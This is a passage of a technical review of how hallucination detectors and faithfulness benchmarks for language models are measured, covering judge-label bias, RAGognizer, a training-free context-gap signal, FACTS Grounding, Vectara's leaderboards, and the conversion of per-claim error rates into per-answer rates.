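The Claude judge appears nearly perfect when scored against labels from another LLM judge. That other judge agreed with people on only 74.9% of answers, so the two judges evidently make many of the same mistakes. A study that relied on such labels would overstate the Claude judge's F1 by 24 points and rank it far above the fine-tuned model, when the true difference is three points. Random mistakes in the labels instead make good detectors look worse.

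Wrong labels did less harm in training. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, and the judge given only three examples hardly changed. Random flips produced the lowest score, so these results don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that realistic mistakes hinder detectors more than random ones.

### When the context conflicts with memory

A detector's performance may also depend on whether the context agrees with what the model learned in training. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) trained Qwen3 4B to write answers and estimate whether each token is hallucinated. Their training data follows the HalluRAG method, with Wikipedia facts from after 23 May 2024 and labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash. About half of the prompts lack the passage needed to answer.

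Their detector transferred well, with a token-level AUC of 0.933 on its own test set and 0.903 on RAGTruth's questions, which it had not trained on. LettuceDetect, which trained on RAGTruth, scored 0.956 there but only 0.610 on the new set. LettuceDetect may have trained on too few invented answers to unanswerable questions and learned habits of RAGTruth's annotators that differ from Gemini's.

The researchers then used questions about popular Wikipedia subjects, assuming that models already know the answers. Some prompts included a context that agreed with that knowledge, some included one that contradicted it, and some had no context. These AUCs are for whole answers.

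| Detector | Context agrees | Context conflicts | No context |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer | 0.961 | 0.938 | 0.693 |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 0.981 | 0.954 | 0.685 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.966 | 0.935 | 0.309 |
| HallucinationProbes | 0.974 | 0.851 | 0.723 |

HallucinationProbes uses a Llama model's internal states and learned to treat the model's own knowledge as the reference. It works well when that knowledge agrees with the context but loses 12 points when the two conflict. The other three detectors lose at most about three points. Without a context, the task is to tell true answers from false ones, so the low scores in the last column are weak evidence about faithfulness. LettuceDetect scores 0.935 on conflicting contexts, which shows that its failure on Ridder and colleagues' own test set was not a general failure on new data.

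### A signal that needs no training

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tests a simple signal that doesn't have to learn from labelled answers. A language model calculates the probability of each sentence twice, once with the context and once without:

**gap = average over the sentence's tokens of [log P(token with context) − log P(token without context)]**

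Suppose the average log-probability of "The bridge was rebuilt in 1968" is −0.4 with the context and −2.0 without it. The gap is 1.6, so the sentence seems to depend on the context. If "It carries 4,000 cars a day" scores −1.9 and −2.1, the gap is only 0.2, and the detector flags the sentence as possibly unsupported.

Bouke puts all examples from a source document in either the development data or the test data. This matters most for TofuEval, where 884 summaries describe only 50 meetings, so with a random split a detector could be trained on other summaries of the meetings it is tested on. The table gives AUCs for single sentences, with the gap calculated using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

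| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap and other features, refitted on each dataset | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

Only the first row tests transfer, because the gap needs no fitting except for its cut-off, and the cut-off doesn't affect AUC. The refitted detector's scores hold up within each of RAGTruth's tasks, unlike ReDeEP's. They are 0.775 for summaries, 0.736 for data-to-text writing and 0.800 for question answering.

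Bouke attributes the weak results on RAGBench to short factual answers that a model can produce from memory. Removing the passage hardly changes the probability of such an answer, so a supported sentence looks unsupported. But the judge, which compares the sentence with the text directly, also did much worse on RAGBench. GPT-4's labels and the truncation of contexts or answers in about 23% of cases may both be part of the reason.

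The gap is less accurate than the judge, but with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it reached 0.717 on RAGTruth using about 1/47 of the judge's computation.

### When a specialised detector is enough

Many applications don't need a detector that works on every kind of text. A hospital that summarises one type of record can train a detector on those summaries. It may even be an advantage if the detector learns the habits of the hospital's annotators, provided they apply the standard the hospital wants.

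Singh and colleagues compared a classifier trained only on RAGTruth with their general one, which was trained on nearly five times as much data, drawn from five datasets. The RAGTruth-only classifier had the higher AUC on RAGTruth with all seven readers, by 0.013 to 0.023. LettuceDetect also scored higher on RAGTruth's questions than any other detector in Ridder and colleagues' comparison.

A specialised detector still has to beat a rule that uses only the type of request, one of the checks Dubanowska and colleagues recommend. If the hospital's discharge letters contain errors far more often than its referral letters, a detector could get a good pooled score just by telling the two types apart. The hospital would also need to retest the detector after replacing the model that writes the summaries, because the new model may make different mistakes even if the records stay the same.

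## What the measurements show about instruction-tuned models

An instruction-tuned model should keep to a supplied text better than its base model, at least when prompted to. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that their tuned model made up content about half as often as GPT-3. Later comparisons of open models mostly found an improvement too, but their evidence is weaker than their summaries suggest.

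### Base models and their tuned versions

*The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) scored open models from 2023 and earlier on two sets of tasks, one for faithfulness and one for factuality. The table shows how seven tuned models differ from their base models, in points out of 100.

| Tuned model | Base model | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 7B | +0.8 | +2.4 |
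| Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Llama 2 13B | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | Mistral 7B | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | Falcon 7B | +0.8 | −2.8 |

The paper's text describes tuned models as more faithful than their base models, but Vicuna and Zephyr are less faithful than theirs. The three models tuned from Mistral 7B differ by up to eight points, so how a model is tuned seems to matter more than whether it is tuned.

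The faithfulness score also mixes tasks that measure different things. Some test support fairly directly, such as one that replaces the answer in a passage with another name and checks whether the model gives the new name. But the score also includes summaries graded by ROUGE, which Maynez and colleagues found to be a poor guide to faithfulness, and a test of following detailed instructions that has no source text. Hong and colleagues attribute Mistral's gain mainly to summarisation and instruction following, the parts of the score that are least informative about support.

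### Nine metrics and one comparison

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports paired tests of base and tuned models with nine metrics. In FaithDial, a model has to base its reply in a conversation on a supplied piece of knowledge, so the dataset can test faithfulness. TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions and no supplied text, so it tests factuality. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if tuning had no effect.

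| Metric | How it scores a reply | p, FaithDial | p, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | words shared with a reference reply | 0.013 | < 0.001 |
| SacreBLEU | phrases shared with a reference reply | 0.246 | < 0.001 |
| BERTScore | similarity to a reference reply | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Knowledge BERTScore | similarity to the source | 0.116 | < 0.001 |
| UniEval groundedness | trained evaluator | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
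| UniEval consistency | trained evaluator | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Q² | questions about the reply, answered from the source | 0.005 | < 0.001 |
| Critic | entailment model trained on dialogue | 0.013 | < 0.001 |
| LLM judge | GPT-4o-mini | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

Seven of the nine metrics show a significant difference on FaithDial at the usual cut-off of 0.05. A stricter cut-off of 0.05/9 would guard against chance findings across nine tests, and only four of the metrics would meet it. The p-values don't measure the size of the improvement. The comparison between base and tuned models can only use Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, because the study doesn't include both versions of any OPT or Phi model.

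The LLM judge is one of the two metrics that Kulkarni and colleagues trust most, but its FaithDial prompt counts a reply as hallucinated if it disagrees with an expert's reply, or if it contains everything in the expert's reply and more. A reply can therefore fail for adding a detail that the source supports.

The metrics often disagree. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested them on labelled replies from three dialogue collections in the Begin benchmark and on the errors planted in HaluEval. They scored each metric by weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound replies in proportion to how common each is.

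| Metric | Begin, CMU | Begin, Topical-Chat | Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | HaluEval, dialogue | HaluEval, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Q² | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| UniEval consistency | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The consistency metric's score of 0.75 on the CMU replies does not show that it can tell hallucinated replies from the others. At the cut-off that gave the best score, it flagged 2,949 of the 2,950 replies, 83% of which were hallucinated. Its macro-F1 would be about 0.45.

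Refusals also make the metrics disagree. Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their similarity to the source but raised their scores from Critic and the LLM judge. Gemma could therefore appear more or less faithful than other models, depending on the metric.

Tuning probably made most models of this period more faithful, but neither study gives a reliable estimate of how much. The differences between tuned models matter more in practice, since few people would now use a base model to answer questions about a document.

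### With and without a text

RefChecker's human raters found far fewer contradicted claims in seven models' answers when the prompt included a text. Hu, Ru and colleagues report the average share of an answer's claims that were contradicted. The last column is calculated from their counts of all claims.

| Setting | Contradicted | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 25% | 55% |
| Noisy context | 13% | 13% |
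| Accurate context | 6% | 9% |

Each setting has its own 100 questions, so this is not a controlled experiment. All the questions were picked as hard cases, so the 6% does not measure the rate in everyday use. The 55% is particularly hard to interpret because the evidence was a single Wikipedia paragraph, and a true claim from elsewhere in the article would count as not mentioned.

Hu, Ru and colleagues also found that claims whose wording came largely from the context were more likely to be supported. A model can therefore improve its score by quoting more, whether or not the user wants quotations.

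A better comparison keeps the questions and the model the same. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) put 1,000 short factual questions to GPT-5.4 three times, with and without a tool that searched 1,000 documents. Without the documents, the model answered 29% correctly and 55% wrongly, and declined the rest. With them, it answered 95% correctly and 2% wrongly. These figures measure whether the answers were correct, not whether the documents supported them. The questions also come from a set designed to be difficult for models, so the gain on everyday questions would probably be smaller.

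### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding tests longer answers based on longer texts. Google launched it in December 2024 with 1,719 examples. It made 860 public and kept 859 private so that developers can't train on the whole test. Each example has a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), 29% of the examples are medical and 22% legal, and the rest cover technology, finance and retail. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that the documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. They excluded requests that need mathematics, complex reasoning or expert knowledge.

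In the original version, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged every answer:

1. Each judge decides whether the answer meets the request. If all three say no, the answer fails.
2. Each judge decides whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer.
3. The score is the share of answers that pass, averaged over the three judges.

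The first step is meant to stop a model from scoring well by saying little. If a user asks why revenue fell and the model replies only that the company faced challenges, the answer is faithful but useless. But the filter is weak, since the published error rates imply that GPT-4o, one of the three judges, caught only about 19% of the inadequate answers in a human-labelled test. All three judges have to agree to reject an answer, so together they would catch no more than that.

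The judges also often misjudged whether answers were supported. On about 400 human-labelled answers, Gemini passed 56% of those that people had marked as unsupported, Claude 45% and GPT-4o 32%. They rejected 5%, 11% and 17% of the supported answers, respectively.

Judging errors can shrink the differences between models' scores. On average, the judges passed 89% of supported answers and 45% of unsupported ones. If 90% of a model's answers were supported, its score would be 0.90 × 89 + 0.10 × 45, or 84.6%. If only 80% were supported, it would be 80.2%. A true gap of ten points would therefore shrink to about four, assuming that the judges made errors at the same rates on every model. The top score at launch was 83.6%, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o scored 78.8%, and the real difference between the two may have been larger than the measured 4.8 points.

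Google replaced the judges in December 2025. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for 15 models, including the nine below. The last column shows scores from a separate test, in which models answer short factual questions from memory. The margins are 95% intervals.

| Model | Grounding, version 2 (%) | Questions from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 | 63.2 ± 2.0 |
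| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 | 30.7 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 | 76.4 ± 1.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 ± 3.3 | 30.6 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 ± 2.3 | 16.0 ± 1.5 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 ± 2.3 | 58.6 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 | 43.2 ± 2.1 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 | 57.1 ± 2.1 |

The judges changed between the two published tables, and no model appears in both, so the drop in the top score from 83.6% to 74.2% does not mean that models got worse. All 15 models are now at least a year old.

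Newer models in the table are not always more faithful. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) highlights Gemini 3 Pro's improvement on search and memory questions but does not discuss its lower grounding score. Newer models may score lower because they write longer answers, which have more chances to fail. Differences in how much reasoning each model did could also matter.

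Knowing facts and keeping to a given text are clearly different abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched GPT-5 on grounding despite a much lower memory score, while o3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 from memory but only about half as high on grounding. Google built the benchmark and makes three of its four highest-scoring models, and judge models can give higher scores to models from their own family. So small leads for Gemini deserve some caution.

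### Vectara's two leaderboards

Vectara, a company that sells tools for retrieval-augmented generation, has ranked models by their summaries since 2023. It gives each model a set of unpublished articles to summarise, then scores the summaries from 0 to 1 with its own hallucination-detection model, HHEM. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

Keeping the articles private makes it harder to train for the test, but the ranking still depends on HHEM's mistakes. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated summaries and wrongly flags 3% of sound ones. A model that hallucinates in 2% of its summaries would have a measured rate of 4.5%, and about two thirds of the flagged summaries would be sound. A model that hallucinates in 4% would have a measured rate of 6.1%.

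Vectara's researchers cite the limitations of existing detectors as the reason for a second leaderboard, which they describe in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. It uses FaithJudge, an LLM judge whose prompt includes hallucinations that people have marked, and covers question answering and data-to-text writing as well as summaries. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for 12 models, including these:

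| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.7% |

All 12 published rates are consistent with a test of 511 answers per model (for example, 32/511 is 6.26%). If the test was that size, the two Gemini models differ by two answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o differ by one. The gap between Gemini and GPT-4.1 would be about 27 answers, which is too large to be mostly chance.

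GPT-4.1 fails 12% of the time here and 54% of the time on FACTS Grounding. The rates differ so much because the two benchmarks use different texts, requests, judges and definitions of failure. Rates from different leaderboards therefore can't be compared, even to rank two models.

### Questions the documents cannot answer

In August 2026, Do Rosario and colleagues tested how three commercial products respond when their documents lack the answer. They had collected one web page for each of 1,000 questions, later found that the pages lacked the answers to 18 of them, and kept those 18 as a test. A product that answers one of these questions must be using something other than its documents, presumably the model's memory, so even a correct answer counts as a violation.

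| Product and model | Correct, all questions | Declined, all questions | Unanswerable questions answered | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI file search, GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 | 6 |
| Gemini File Search, Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 | 33 |
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 | 6 |

The 54 trials are the 18 questions asked three times each. Gemini had the highest accuracy, partly because it almost never declined. When the products answered, they were right 97% to 98% of the time overall, but 29 of their 74 answers to the unanswerable questions were wrong. On private documents such as contracts, where a model has no correct answer in memory, Do Rosario and colleagues expect worse results. That seems likely, though they didn't test it.

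The main score gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −4 for a wrong one. A product that is right with probability p earns p − 4(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. Any answer to one of the 18 unanswerable questions loses 4 points. OpenAI's product scored highest with 0.86, Gemini's scored 0.79 and CustomGPT.ai's scored 0.77. CustomGPT.ai ranked last despite having the fewest violations because it also declined about 10% of the questions that its documents could answer.

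All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but they published their logs, and their own product didn't score highest. They instructed OpenAI's and Gemini's products to keep to the documents and gave them a phrase for declining, but they didn't instruct CustomGPT.ai's product to decline. Gemini's product still answered nearly every unanswerable question, despite its instructions. The gap between it and the other two is too large for the small sample to explain, but 18 questions are too few to rank OpenAI's product against CustomGPT.ai's.

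### From a rate per claim to a rate per answer

A low error rate per claim can still mean that many answers contain an error. If each claim has the same probability p of being unsupported, and errors are independent of one another, then for an answer with n claims

**chance of at least one unsupported claim = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Unsupported claims | Answer with 6 claims | 20 claims | 60 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
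| 0.1% | 0.6% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 6% | 18% | 45% |
| 2% | 11% | 33% | 70% |
| 6% | 31% | 71% | 98% |

A model with a 1% error rate per claim would thus make at least one error in nearly half of its 60-claim reports.

Real errors are not independent, because a model that misreads one sentence may base several claims on it, and some documents are more confusing than others. Suppose that 100 answers have six claims each and six of the 600 claims are unsupported. If each error falls in a different answer, 6% of the answers contain an error, but if one answer contains all six, only 1% do. In general, when all answers have n claims, the share of answers with an unsupported claim lies between p and n × p. The formula gives a figure near the top of that range when p is small.

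RefChecker's noisy-context answers average about five claims, and roughly a quarter of those claims are contradicted by the context or not mentioned in it. If errors were independent and every answer had five claims, 76% of the answers would contain at least one error (1 − 0.75⁵), but Chen and colleagues report that 44.5% do. Differences in answer length explain some of the gap, and errors clustering in the same answers probably explains much of the rest.

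A failure rate per answer can also be converted to a rate per claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed about 26% of the FACTS Grounding examples. If every failure came from an unsupported claim, the judges made no mistakes and each answer had 20 independent claims, 1.5% of claims would be unsupported. A user who needs one date from a contract would care most about the rate for that kind of claim. Someone who forwards whole summaries to a client needs the rate per answer, measured on summaries of similar length.
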